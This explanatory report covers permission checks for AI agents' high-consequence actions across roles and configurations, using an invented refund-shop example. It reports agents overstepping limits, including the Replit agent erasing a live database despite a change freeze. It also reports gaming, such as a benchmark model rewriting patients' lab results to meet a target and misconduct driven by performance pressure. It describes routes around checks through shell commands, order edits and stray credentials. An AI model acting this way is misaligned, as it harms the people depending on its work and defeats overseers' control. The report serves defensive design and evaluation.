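# Checking AI agents' permissions for high-consequence actions in every role and configuration

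## Tools, permissions and high-consequence actions

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by choosing and making tool calls, which are structured requests to run a program or use an outside service. An agent can send an email, pay a supplier or delete a folder itself, while a chatbot only produces text for a person to act on. Whether a call succeeds depends on the agent's permissions, which are what the surrounding systems let it do, regardless of its instructions. Companies often run one agent in several settings with different permissions in each. This raises the question of whether they must check those permissions in every setting, at least for actions that could do serious damage.

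The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes an agentic AI system as an AI model together with external tools, data sources, memory and planning workflows. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, released the guidance on May 1 jointly with the Australian centre and four other national agencies. Tools matter most for permissions. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 tools that developers had published since November 2024 and separated those that read or analyse data from "action" tools, which change something outside the model, for example by editing a file or steering a drone. Action tools' share of use, measured by download counts, rose from 27% to 65% in sixteen months. Downloads show what developers installed, not what agents then did with it, and 90% of them were for software work.

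### The path of a tool call

Suppose an online shop runs an agent that handles refunds, and a customer asks for $60 back on a broken lamp. The model has descriptions of the available tools, including one that issues refunds. It outputs structured text with that tool's name, the order number and the amount. No money has moved yet because, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it, "The model never runs anything on its own."

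The software around the model, called the harness, reads the model's tool call and passes it on, refuses it or holds it for approval. After the tool runs, the harness returns the result to the model, which may request another tool. This repeats until the model makes no more requests. Anthropic runs a few tools, such as web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the work is usually complete before the customer's software receives the call. The customer can choose whether to enable these tools but generally cannot stop an individual use.

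The same tool call may run, wait for an answer or fail depending on harness settings that don't appear in the call. For Claude Code, its coding agent, and the accompanying developer kit, Anthropic lists six stages that a call can pass through, in this order: the developer's own scripts, rules that deny, rules that force a question, the permission mode, rules that allow, and a function the developer supplies to decide whatever remains. A deny rule holds in every mode. An allow rule approves the tools it lists but doesn't restrict the agent to them. If a developer lists only the file-reading tool as allowed and then selects the mode that bypasses permission prompts, the agent can also write files and run shell commands, because that mode approves nearly everything else. Likewise, the developer's function can't block a call that an earlier stage approves, because the call never reaches it. In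 "don't ask" mode, a call that would have prompted a question fails.

If the harness lets the refund through, the software that runs the tool attaches a credential, a key or token that shows the outside service what access someone has granted. Many agents reach services through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to tools. The protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires a token with every web request. The server must confirm that the token is valid and was issued for that server. It returns one error code if the token is missing or invalid, and another if the token is valid but its scope, the named portion of access it covers, is too narrow. In the second case, the agent's software can apply for a wider token. The protocol also advises software to request only the scopes it needs, an instance of least privilege. All of this is optional, however, and a server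 that runs on the agent's own machine is supposed to take its credentials from the environment, which in practice means keys already present there.

The payment service makes the final decision. It may reject the request because the token has expired, because the amount exceeds the price of the lamp, or for any other reason in its code. It normally receives the credential and the request, but not the conversation that led to them. The harness and the service are both enforcement points, places in a system that allow or reject a request, but they use different information.

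### Instruction, ability, permission and authority

Four facts about the refund agent are easy to confuse: what people have told it, what its tools let it do, what the systems around it permit, and whose authority it uses.

A standing instruction to the shop's model, such as "Never refund more than $200", affects what the model is likely to request but can't block a larger refund once the model requests it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that training a model never to do something also gives only a statistical guarantee, which varies with the input and surrounding context. AWS's guidance, *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization*, treats authorization by prompt alone as insufficient and calls for a deterministic check outside the model before any tool runs. In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform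 Replit erased the records in a live database even though its user had repeatedly declared a freeze on changes. The agent could do this because it held a credential for the database and the freeze was only an instruction, as UT Austin's lecture *Authorization you build* explains.

What an agent can do depends on its tools and what they can reach. In an example from Stein, ChatGPT can open a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, a browser tool with the user's login, or a code-running tool with the right tokens. Removing the Drive tool leaves the other two routes open. General-purpose tools such as browsers and command lines make it hard to list everything an agent can do. In Claude Code, a rule against edits in a folder stops the agent's file tools and common shell commands, but Anthropic warns that a script run by the agent can still write there if it opens the files itself.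 Preventing this requires a restriction in the operating system.

An agent can do only what every enforcement point on the path to an action allows. For example, a refund tool may accept any amount, so the agent can request $5,000, while the payment service caps the agent's account at $200. A credential can also permit far more than the connected tools use, and that surplus stays hidden until someone connects another tool. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) call this tool-set drift in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, and note that it expands what an agent can do without a new code release.

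Authority concerns the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes the agent's token as its owner's authority on loan, limited in scope and time and revocable. The owner consents once, when the authorization server issues the token, but the agent may use it hundreds of calls later for something the owner never imagined. A valid token therefore shows that access was granted, but not that anyone wanted this particular action. Scopes are too coarse to establish that. Surapani and colleagues observe that a scope for sending email specifies neither the recipient nor the task. AWS also warns that when software fails to pass on the user's identity, every call runs with the agent's own permissions. A customer entitled to see one order would then be using an agent that can open all of them.

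### Grading an action by its consequences

A high-consequence action is one whose harm is large and hard to undo, or falls on people who did not agree to it. Judging that means asking whether anyone can reverse the action, how much it touches, and who bears the loss if it is wrong. Published schemes use similar criteria. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* advises developers to rate each tool low, medium or high according to whether it reads or writes, whether its effects are reversible, which account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. Its examples of high-risk actions include large refunds. UT Austin sorts effects into five tiers. Merging its two tiers of reversible work, private and shared, leaves four grades:

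- Read: looking up an order, inspecting a log.
- Reversible write: editing a draft, or changing a note in a system that keeps old versions.
- Outside effect: emailing a customer, publishing a page, paying an ordinary refund.
- Irreversible or security-changing: deleting the only copy of customer records, making an account an administrator, replacing a master key, moving heavy machinery near people.

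Changes to access rights belong in the most serious grade, even though an administrator can often reverse them in seconds, because they expand what every later call can do until they are reversed.

Reversibility alone would be a poor way to classify actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers a sample of 998,481 tool calls, of which 0.8%, or about 8,000, looked irreversible. Its example is an email to a customer. An email can't be unsent, but one mistaken delivery notice does little harm, and UT Austin's lecture places email a tier below deletion. The same email becomes a high-consequence action if it goes to 200,000 people or contains another customer's bank details. Reading data can also have serious consequences. On Anthropic's ten-point risk scale, retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 and autonomous cryptocurrency trading 2.2. A Claude model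 assigned these scores, and Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real, because simulated and real trades can look identical as requests.

A tool's name is not enough to grade its actions, because "delete" may remove a temporary file or a company's ledger. Claude Code partly accounts for this. In the mode that accepts file edits, it runs the ordinary delete command inside the working folder without asking, but it does not do so for locations it recognises as critical, such as the user's home directory.

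Labels are a limited guide to a tool's risk. The Model Context Protocol lets a server label a tool as read-only or destructive, but the project's post on these labels (Model Context Protocol, 2026) stresses that they are hints, which a dishonest server can set falsely, and that they enforce nothing. Even an accurate label describes a tool in isolation. A tool that searches email becomes much more dangerous in a session that also includes a tool for sending data out and exposes the model to text from strangers. Whether a tool reaches "outside" also depends on where it runs, since the boundary may be one machine or a whole corporate network. Similarly, the stakes ratings in Stein's survey are based on the occupations each tool supports, which suits a survey of the market but cannot distinguish between two calls to the same tool.

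### Role, configuration and context

The grade of a call and whether it goes through depend largely on the context in which the agent runs. A context is a role together with a configuration. The role is the agent's job and the environment it works in, such as customer service, internal coding or a test before release. The configuration is the settings in force during a run: the permission mode, the credentials, network access, the connected tools, and whether a person is present.

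Configurations can differ for reasons that have little to do with safety. Claude Code now starts interactive sessions in "auto" mode, in which a second model reviews actions in the user's place. Unattended runs start in "manual" mode, in which a call that needs approval fails unless someone has arranged the approval in advance. According to Anthropic, some unattended runs could start in auto mode before version 2.1.302, for example when a developer had turned off telemetry (the reporting of usage data), so a privacy choice could change which actions went ahead without a person's approval. Users also change the settings. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve everything automatically about 20% of the time, and that this share passed 40% by 750 sessions.

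The shop's refund agent, an invented example, runs in three contexts with the same model and the same refund tool.

| Setting | Customer-service assistant | Unattended nightly job | Model under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Answer customers in a chat | Work through the day's returned parcels | Try out a new model before release |
| Person present | The customer, with an employee on call | Nobody until morning | A tester, who reads the logs afterwards |
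| Permission mode | Refunds above $200 wait for the employee | Listed tools run without asking | All prompts off |
| Credential | Token for this customer's orders | Service account for every order | Test key for a simulated payment service |
| Tools | Order lookup, refund, email | The same, plus bulk edits to order records | All of the tools in the other two contexts |
| Network | The shop's own services | The shop's services and its bank | Closed, according to the test plan |
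| Usual scale | One refund at a time | Several thousand a night | No real refunds |

If the model requests a $900 refund in the chat, the harness holds the call until the employee decides. At night there is nobody to ask, and UT Austin stresses that an unattended program has an approval step only if someone has built one. The shop wrote its $200 rule only into the chat assistant's harness, so the nightly harness passes the call on, and the refund goes through because the service account has permission to issue it. If the model has misread a form that appears in every parcel, it repeats the error thousands of times before morning.

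In testing, the same request moves no money, so the testers turned off the approval prompts. This is safe only while the test machine uses the test key. If an engineer copies the live key onto it to fix a connection error, the next $900 request will make a real payment without an approval prompt, even though the model, the instructions and the refund tool have not changed.

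## What it means for a check to hold in every context

The $900 refund went through at night because the shop had written its $200 rule only into the chat assistant's harness. The obvious repair is to check refunds in every context, but that promise can mean three different things:

- Presence: wherever the agent could issue a refund, an enforcement point decides on it before any money moves.
- Uniform verdict: the same refund gets the same answer wherever the agent requests it.
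- Verification: someone has shown, for each of those contexts, that the check there works.

For an action *a*, let reach(*a*) be the set of contexts in which the agent could carry out *a*, and let v(*a*, *c*) be the verdict on *a* in context *c* (allow, refuse or hold for approval). Presence means that for every *c* in reach(*a*), there is a verdict v(*a*, *c*) before the action takes effect. A uniform verdict means that v(*a*, *c*) = v(*a*, *c′*) for every pair of contexts. Verification means having evidence, for every *c* in reach(*a*), that the verdict is the one the shop's policy prescribes. Only uniformity compares contexts with one another, so a shop can have presence and verification without it. A shop can also have uniformity alone, since one with no checks allows every refund in every context.

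Suppose the repaired shop gets a request for a $300 refund. In the chat, the harness holds it for the employee. At night, when there is nobody to ask, the check allows it if the warehouse has scanned the returned parcel and otherwise leaves it for the morning. In the test, the check allows it after confirming that the payment key is a test key. The outcomes should differ, but in every context the request is checked before a refund is issued.

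The same point applies to tasks. In *Sapien*, Google researchers Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe that a call to send money is right when the user has asked to refund last week's payer, but is theft when the user has asked for a summary of an inbox. One fixed rule would have to permit the theft or block the refund, so they give up uniformity and have their system write a policy for each task. They assume the check's presence, meaning that it covers every call the agent proposes and nothing can bypass it. Whoever installs the system must ensure that this is true.

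A context-invariant check on a high-consequence action is present, and has been shown to work, in every context where the agent could take that action. The literature has no settled name for this combination of presence and verification. Whether an agent could take an action depends on its tools and credentials, not its job description. For example, a nightly job whose service account permits a $900 refund needs the check, even if nobody intends the job to issue refunds. An assistant with no payment credential and no way to obtain one doesn't need a refund check, but someone has to confirm that it can't obtain one.

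Some answers should still be the same in every context. A permission ceiling is a limit that no role, task or user setting can raise. If the shop sets a ceiling of $500 per order, the check rejects a $900 refund in the chat, at night and in the test, but its decisions on smaller refunds can vary.

### The reference monitor

These requirements are much older than AI agents. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) was written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The panel of specialists behind the report assumed that a legitimate user might be hostile and able to run any program. They recommended building systems around a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what is authorized. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, always invoked,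 and small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

"Always invoked" is the requirement that the check be present in every context. Keeping the check small makes it possible to verify, and protecting it from tampering keeps that verification valid. None of these requirements means the check must reach the same decision for every user or program. Anderson's example is a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing it might access, and the entries differ from row to row.

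Anderson then applied the requirements to a real machine, the HIS 635 with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. To read or write data, however, the program had to call on the operating system, most of which ran without that confinement, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because it and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse. An agent's harness can have the same flaw. If a refund tool checks amounts carefully but the agent also has a general command line, the command line, like the unconfined operating system, may let the agent bypass the check.

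Anderson also concluded that if the check is suspended for a group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. Exempting an agent from a check therefore means relying on its language model as a security mechanism, and no language model is small enough to analyse completely.

The panel also put little trust in testing a system by attacking it. Every known team of specialists that had tried to break into the systems of the day had succeeded, and the panel believed that even a failed attempt would leave a system's security unknown. Showing that a check works has to involve more than finding that nobody has got past it yet. For a rule that compares an amount with a limit, the shop can do more by sending refunds just below, at and above the limit in each context, reading the few lines of code that compare them,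 and confirming that no other route leads to the payment service.

Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), turned experience of this kind into design principles. Their principle of complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object for authority, in normal operation and also during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, which an agent's operator would call configurations. They were wary of speeding a system up by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. They also warned that errors creating an unwanted access path stay hidden in normal use, because ordinary users don't try such paths. So months of nightly runs without incident are poor evidence that the nightly check exists.

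Their principle of fail-safe defaults is to refuse access unless a rule permits it, because mistakes are then easier to notice. An error in a rule that grants access tends to make the system refuse something legitimate, and somebody soon complains, but an error in a rule that excludes access lets through something the system should have stopped, and people may not notice. The shop's $200 rule was an exclusion, so when it was missing from the nightly harness, the system appeared to be working normally. If the nightly job had needed an explicit grant for refunds, the omission would have shown up the next morning as a pile of unpaid refunds.

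Surapani and colleagues apply complete mediation to agents by deciding permission for each tool call, instead of issuing a broad credential when the session starts. This is necessary but may not be enough. In their survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out that one agent action can set off effects in several tools, other agents and outside services. An operator who checks the call has not necessarily checked those effects.

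### Permissions as an intersection

A simple formula describes how the limits on an agent should combine:

permissions in force = ceiling ∩ role ∩ task ∩ user's own rights

Each term is a set of permitted actions, and ∩ keeps only the actions that are in every set. The result is always a subset of the ceiling, whatever the other terms contain. Even if an administrator gives a role every permission in the company, the role cannot exceed the ceiling. Here is the formula applied to the refund agent, with the ceiling at $500.

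| Term | Customer-service chat | Nightly job | Model under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | $500 per order, and never more than the price | The same | The same |
| Role | Refunds on any order, with approval above $200 | Refunds of any size on any order | Refunds of any size through the test key |
| Task | The broken lamp, price $60 | Parcels returned today | Orders in the test plan |
| User's own rights | This customer's orders | No user signed in | No user signed in |
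| Permissions in force | Up to $60 on the lamp | Up to $500 on each of today's parcels | Simulated refunds up to $500 on test orders |

If the employee in the chat wants to refund $900, they have to do it from the shop's own back office, because approving the agent's request can't authorize it.

Cloud services already work this way in part. AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* describes a boundary that limits what a user's other policies can grant but grants nothing itself. In its example, the user Shirley has a boundary covering three services and a policy that allows her only to create new users. The two don't overlap, so Shirley can do nothing. Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* applies the same rule to applications that act for a signed-in user. The application can do only what both it and the user are permitted to do.

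Microsoft also lets an application act on its own, with no user signed in, for automation and backup. This is a weak spot in the formula, because leaving the user's permissions out of the intersection has the same effect as setting them to "everything". Unattended runs therefore have the fewest limits. The shop could fill the gap by naming a responsible employee and using that employee's refund rights as the fourth term.

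The same logic should apply at each step when agents hand work to other agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) requires an agent that delegates a subtask to pass on only the strict subset of resources that the subtask needs. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, formalizes this idea using scopes with four parts: permitted resources, permitted types of action, permitted classes of data, and forbidden combinations of actions. Combining two scopes takes the intersection of the first three parts and the union of the forbidden combinations, so delegation can never add permissions or remove prohibitions. Muruaga proves that the damage an agent could do never grows from one delegation to the next, provided that each agent inherits its predecessor's spending record as well as its limits, since otherwise every new agent would start with a full budget.

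### How the intersection fails

The formula describes a policy, which has no effect until credentials and rules implement it. Zhou and Zhang relate the two as α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧. Here P is the approved policy, M(P) the credentials and rules that implement it, E the effects they make possible, and α a translation of those effects into the policy's own terms. Everything the implementation allows, once translated, must fall within what the policy allows, ⟦P⟧. In their example, a user approves sending one summary to Alice, and the policy records this correctly, but the system issues a credential that permits sending mail in general. The mail service validates the credential correctly and would deliver anything to anyone.

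In the refund agent's case, the most common way to break the condition is through a second path to the same effect. The nightly job has a tool for bulk edits to order records. If the payment service automatically refunds any order marked "cancelled", the agent can cause a $900 refund without touching the refund tool or its limit. AWS documents a comparable gap in its permissions boundaries. In its example, the boundary for a user called Nikhil doesn't mention the service that stores secrets, so his own policies can't give him access to it. But if someone attaches a policy to a particular secret and names Nikhil in it, he can read that secret, because leaving the service out of the boundary doesn't limit this kind of grant. An explicit denial in the boundary would have blocked him. Leaving an action out of a boundary meant to cap permissions may therefore be too weak, and the operator should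 explicitly deny the action.

A check's coverage also depends on where it sits. According to *Kairos* (2026), monitors placed where the harness dispatches tool calls cover only the actions that an agent declares. The Kairos monitor runs on the host machine, at the point where all input and output passes, and an isolation layer closes other channels, so its coverage is as good as the isolation. For the shop, the check is better placed in the payment service, which receives refunds from both the refund tool and edited orders.

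A stray credential, such as the live key copied onto the test machine, breaks the condition in a different way. The agent then has the permissions in the intersection plus whatever that key allows. Narrowing the role or the task doesn't help, because neither limits what the key can do. A ceiling that the payment service applies to the shop's whole account would still block the $900 refund, but a ceiling written into the test harness would apply only to calls that go through the harness.

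Agents can also exceed a limit together while each stays within its own. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that is allowed to buy one item and asks two other agents to buy it. Each has a limit of one, so both purchases are permitted and the user gets two items. In the shop, the chat assistant could refund $500 on an order and the nightly job another $400, though neither refund alone would exceed the ceiling. The survey's remedy is a shared record in which an agent reserves part of the limit before acting, reading the record and reserving the amount in one indivisible step. If a purchase times out, it may still have gone through, so the amount must stay reserved until the service confirms what happened.

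Pooling can also happen across kinds of action. An agent that may read confidential files and may send email can leak the files without exceeding either permission, so Muruaga's scopes include a list of forbidden combinations. Muruaga tested this by inserting the harmful call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so that the result didn't depend on whether a model would be fooled. In all four domains of AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking tasks with attacks built in, the share of successful leaks fell from between 75% and 100% to zero. Completion of ordinary tasks also fell, by 8.6 and 13.9 percentage points in the two settings tested. The guarantee holds only if somebody has listed every forbidden combination and the system admits requests one at a time.

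The remaining failure is a limit that can be changed through a setting. If the $500 limit is a line in a file on the machine where the nightly agent runs, and the agent can write files there, the limit is only a default that the agent can change. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that to find out whether a person can open a file, one must also ask whether that person can change who may open it, then whether the person can change who may make that change, and so on. In AWS's worked example, an administrator, María, lets a colleague, Zhang, create users only if he attaches a set permissions boundary to them. She also explicitly denies him permission to edit the boundary policies or remove a boundary from anyone. When Zhang forgets to attach the boundary to a new user, the system refuses to create the user. Even so, Zhang can create users with access to stored files that he cannot open himself,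 and AWS notes that María is in effect trusting him with that access.

### The case for checking every context

The argument for context-invariant checks has four premises:

1. The harm an action does depends on what is done to what, and not on the label of the role in which the agent does it.
2. An agent's behaviour in one context is weak evidence about its behaviour in another.
3. The permissions in force often differ from the ones people intended.
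4. Checking costs less than the harm it prevents.

A company might leave a context unchecked because it is only a test, the agent has behaved well elsewhere, the written policy already forbids the action, or checking is too expensive. If the premises hold, none of these reasons is good enough. The company then needs a check in every context, because calling a context a test or relying on past behaviour doesn't protect it. It also needs to verify the check in every context, because the written permissions may not be the real ones.

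The argument fails if any premise is false. If agents behaved identically in all roles, one thorough test would cover them all, so the argument depends heavily on experiments that vary an agent's role. If permissions always matched intentions, reading the policy would be enough, but the incidents of 2026 are evidence that they don't. The premise about cost is plainly false for trivial actions, so the argument covers only high-consequence ones. Even for those, whether that premise holds depends on how many contexts someone has to test. Unlike the others, the premise about harm can be supported mostly by reasoning.

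Suppose the agent deletes the only copy of the shop's customer records. The records are gone whether the agent was running as a support assistant or as a maintenance job. If it had run the same command in the same role on a scratch database, the customer records would still be there.

An O'Reilly article on attacks that plant instructions in the text an agent reads reaches the same position from the defender's side. It recommends checking each proposed action against a fixed external policy, regardless of why the agent proposed it. In its example, a purchasing agent tries to approve a $1.2 million invoice against a limit of $50,000, and ordinary code rejects the request. Comparing two numbers has a definite answer, whereas working out whether some text has misled a model is an open-ended problem. For agents that do many kinds of work, the article recommends attaching privileges to the action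 and issuing a dangerous credential only for the moment of use. It gives no measurements to support this design, and it concedes that the approach suits actions with clear parameters better than judgments such as whether an email is fraudulent.

Whether an action is high-consequence depends partly on whether the people it affects agreed to it, and that varies with the task. A $60 transfer is a service to a customer who asked for a refund but a loss to one who did not. So the premise applies only to the role's label, not to the rest of the context. The label does predict harm to some extent, but only as far as it matches the agent's credentials. A research assistant, for example, rarely deletes databases, because it usually lacks the permission, and when it can't delete them, no check is needed.

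### The objection that safety depends on context

In their March 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, questions about an AI model's safety are meaningless unless they specify the setting in which it runs. Their main example is a phishing email that asks the recipient to open a link. The text is ordinary, and the malicious part is the linked web page, which the model never sees. A developer could stop the model from writing such emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. If safety depends this heavily on context, a check meant to hold in every context seems wrong in principle.

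The objection, like the send-money example, is a good reason not to require the same verdict in every context, but it doesn't count against requiring that the check run in every context. The essay's first recommendation is to put defences against misuse mainly outside the model, where the model's output takes effect, and a payment service that inspects every refund is one such defence. The essay is also mainly about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument applies less strongly to accidents and hijacked agents. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a short reply, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the deployment, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Requiring a check to run in every context is compatible with both the essay and the reply.

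The distinction between verdict and presence does not fully answer the objection, because an enforcement point outside the model may also lack context. Without the conversation, the payment service can't tell a generous refund from a mistaken one. Someone has to supply that context, which raises the question of whose word to accept. Zhou and Zhang separate information that informs a decision from information that grants authority. A trusted directory may establish which Alice the user meant. An instruction in a retrieved document to copy in Bob is a request for more permission, and its relevance to the task is not a reason to grant it. By the same reasoning, a line in the agent's instructions stating that the agent is in a test may be useful information, but it does not authorize skipping a check.

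If a model's safety in one setting is weak evidence of its safety in another, then so is a test of the surrounding system, which is a reason to verify each setting separately. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) therefore advises evaluators to reproduce the tools, guardrails and access of the actual deployment. It also advises them to treat certain failures as unacceptable however well the system performs overall.

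### Tests that need weaker safeguards

Testers raise the more practical objection that a rule keeping every check on everywhere seems to forbid tests of what a hostile user could get out of a model. To run these tests, they must remove the safeguards that would stop that user. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want testers to build stronger attack pipelines as an early warning.

The word "safeguards" can refer to a model's refusals or to the checks on its outside access. Refusals are dispositions the model acquired in training, and removing them changes what it is willing to attempt. Outside access consists of networks, credentials and connected services, and if it is left unchecked, the model's attempts can harm different people. A test of what the model would attempt requires removing its refusals, but seldom requires giving it a live payment key. Removing the refusals is a reason to control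 access more strictly, because only the enforcement points can then stop a bad request from taking effect.

Singapore AISI asks that tests reproduce outside tools faithfully in an environment that cannot affect live systems. Realism and isolation are hard to combine, because a perfect copy of a payment service is expensive and a crude one may change how the agent behaves. Some tests will need a real service. In those tests, the check can stay in place and allow real calls only to a short list of addresses and accounts that the testers own.

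### Test accounts, overrides and wrong labels

A test account in the live payment system is an awkward case because it is partly real. Suppose the shop keeps a fictitious customer whose refunds go to a company bank card. Refunds to it do little harm, so the check can be lenient, but it must confirm that the money is going to the company card. The account's name is not good evidence, because an account called "test" can hold administrator rights and employees tend to reuse old accounts. The payment service should recognise the account from its own list, which the agent cannot edit, and apply the full rules to every other account.

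Emergencies seem to require a ceiling that somebody can raise. If the shop has charged thousands of customers twice, staff may want the agent to return all the money within the hour, including amounts above $500. By definition no role, task or user setting can raise the ceiling, so the override has to come from outside the agent's context. A person with separate credentials can issue the large refunds or change the ceiling for an hour. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of separation of privilege, which calls for a lock that needs two keys held by different people, suits this well. Anderson's rule also applies, because the override program becomes part of the security apparatus, so it should be small and the shop should test it before an emergency. An override takes time, and where delay does serious damage, an operator may reasonably set the ceiling higher in advance instead of relying on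 an emergency procedure.

Revoking an agent's credential in an emergency prevents new requests, but Zhou and Zhang note that it does not cancel requests that a service has already accepted. So the shop would have to ask the payment service about each outstanding refund.

The hardest case is an environment with the wrong label. Suppose a machine is marked "test" but holds the live key. A check that reads the label and allows refunds in tests will let real money out, even though its logic is correct. Better logic would not prevent this. *Agenra* (2026) describes a permission checker whose core functions have machine-checked proofs, about as strong an assurance as software offers, but the paper acknowledges that a compromised directory can supply a wrong address while the monitor follows its lookup rule exactly. The monitor also cannot enforce a requirement that nobody wrote into the policy.

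Verification therefore has to cover the facts that a check relies on as well as the rule it applies. The most reliable facts come from the system that the action affects. The payment service has a reliable record of whether a key is live because it issued the key, whereas the test machine has only the label that somebody gave it. If the shop cannot establish which environment a request comes from, the principle of fail-safe defaults implies that it should treat the environment as live.

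## How agents' behaviour changes with role, prompt and tools

The argument for context-invariant checks depends on the assumption that an agent's record in one context is weak evidence about its behaviour in another. For example, if the shop's model has handled refunds in the chat for a year without trouble, that is weak evidence that the same model needs no refund check in the nightly job. Researchers can test the assumption by changing one feature of an agent's context, keeping the rest fixed and counting how often its behaviour changes. Since late 2025 several teams have done this for the agent's role, its stated authority, the software around the model, its tools and the length of the run.

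### The same work in two roles

Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) built 40 scenarios for *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* and have since run them on models from 2026. Each scenario gives the agent a job with rules, a command line in an isolated test environment, and a performance target that conflicts with the rules. In one, an agent recruiting for a clinical trial must invite 50 eligible patients a day. Only 30 of the 55 patients on file qualify, and the agent can edit the files. One model rewrote the laboratory results of the other 25. Four AI judges scored each run from 0 to 5, and a median score of 3 or more counted as deliberate misconduct. Across 12 models, misconduct rates ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20.

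In two of the scenarios, the agent does nearly the same work. It analyses experimental data, checks whether the results pass a statistical threshold and writes a report. The models committed misconduct in 66.7% of runs when the agent was preparing a journal submission, often by manipulating the data, but in only 4.5% when it was preparing an application to renew a research grant. Testing only the grant assistant would have made these models seem fairly safe for this kind of work.

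This gap comes from only one pair of scenarios, however. With 12 models and two versions of each prompt, a scenario has at most 24 runs, so the percentages amount to about sixteen runs against one. Li and colleagues also seem to have noticed this pair in their results rather than picked it in advance, so it is probably among the most extreme of the 780 possible pairs of their 40 scenarios. Each scenario also has its own files and scripts, which may have caused the gap instead of the role. The pair shows that a large gap can occur between similar jobs, but not how often one does.

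The two versions of each prompt make a cleaner comparison, because the files, tools and rules stay the same. One version orders the agent to make sure that the target is met. The other only states the target and what depends on it. Li and colleagues compared 473 pairs of runs:

- In 284 pairs, the agent behaved acceptably under both wordings.
- In 109, it committed misconduct under both.
- In 50, it did so only when ordered to meet the target.
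- In 30, it did so only under the softer wording.

These counts give a rough measure of how well an agent's behaviour under one wording predicts its behaviour under the other. Agents committed misconduct under the direct order in 159 of the 473 pairs (34%), but in only 50 of the 334 pairs (15%) where the agent had behaved well under the softer wording. Good behaviour under the softer wording therefore went with roughly half the risk of misconduct under the direct order, though some of that difference arises because better models behave well more often. This evidence might satisfy an operator whose agent edits drafts, but it is too weak for an agent that can delete the only copy of customer records.

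A model's average misconduct rate can stay about the same when the prompt changes, even when it fails in different scenarios. Llama 4 Maverick's rate was 16.7% under the order and 15.8% under the softer wording, but it failed under both wordings in only two of the ten scenarios in which it failed at least once.

Li and colleagues ran every model at temperature 0, a setting that makes it choose its most probable output. The differences are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, although a small difference in wording may change the output when two options are almost equally probable. They used only one agent design, and no person checked the judges' scores.

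### Telling the agent that it is trusted

A role usually comes with some statement of how far the agent may act alone. Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) varied only that statement in *VESTA*, a test suite later renamed ForesightSafety-SAGE. They ran 12 models through 1,072 scenarios, once with each of two versions of it, for 25,728 runs. In one scenario, a legal assistant handles a contract that a business partner wants published today, although one exhibit is still a draft and the legal sign-off is pending. Both versions list the same duties. The trusting version adds that the agent may operate independently within its normal scope. The warning version adds that actions outside normal operations are strictly prohibited and that the agent must pay attention to the risks of its actions. In every run, another model plays someone who spends up to four turns pressing the agent to go ahead.

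The warning reduced the share of unsafe runs for most models and most kinds of risk. Jia and colleagues show the reductions in a chart but give no average, so the result is better evidence that the warning helps than of how much it helps. Averaged over both versions, 47.1% of runs were unsafe. The warning helped noticeably when the risk was that the agent would exceed its authority, pursue the wrong goal or misread a request. For most models, it did little about risks from misleading information or from errors that build up over a long task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had little room to improve because each was already unsafe in under 10% of runs.

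A reminder takes almost no effort to add, so an operator has good reason to include one. But like any instruction, it does not change the agent's permissions, and the tool that publishes the contract would work with or without it. In the shop, the chat assistant's instructions may be full of limits because employees wrote them with customers in mind, while the nightly job's instructions may be a single line about processing returns. The same model would then be more cautious in the chat, where an employee is on call, than in the nightly job, where nobody is.

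Jia and colleagues used an AI judge here too. When people reviewed 160 of the runs, their labels matched the judge's 78.1% of the time, and two reviewers of the same run agreed 80.0% of the time. Errors of that size make the 47.1% uncertain, but they matter less for comparing the two versions if the judge made the same kinds of mistake in both.

### The software around the model

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) provides the best evidence that context can change without much effect on behaviour. A scaffold is the part of the harness that organises a model's work, for instance by splitting a task into steps. Gringras put the same test questions to six models, both directly and through three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers. The questions measured social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user seems to believe) and whether the model refuses the right requests.

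One scaffold let the model alternate between reasoning and tool calls, and another had a second copy of the model criticise the first draft. With results pooled over all models and tests, each changed the score by less than two percentage points, the margin Gringras had set beforehand as too small to matter. The third scaffold, map-reduce, split a question into sub-questions, used a separate model call to answer each, and combined the answers. It lowered the score by 7.3 points.

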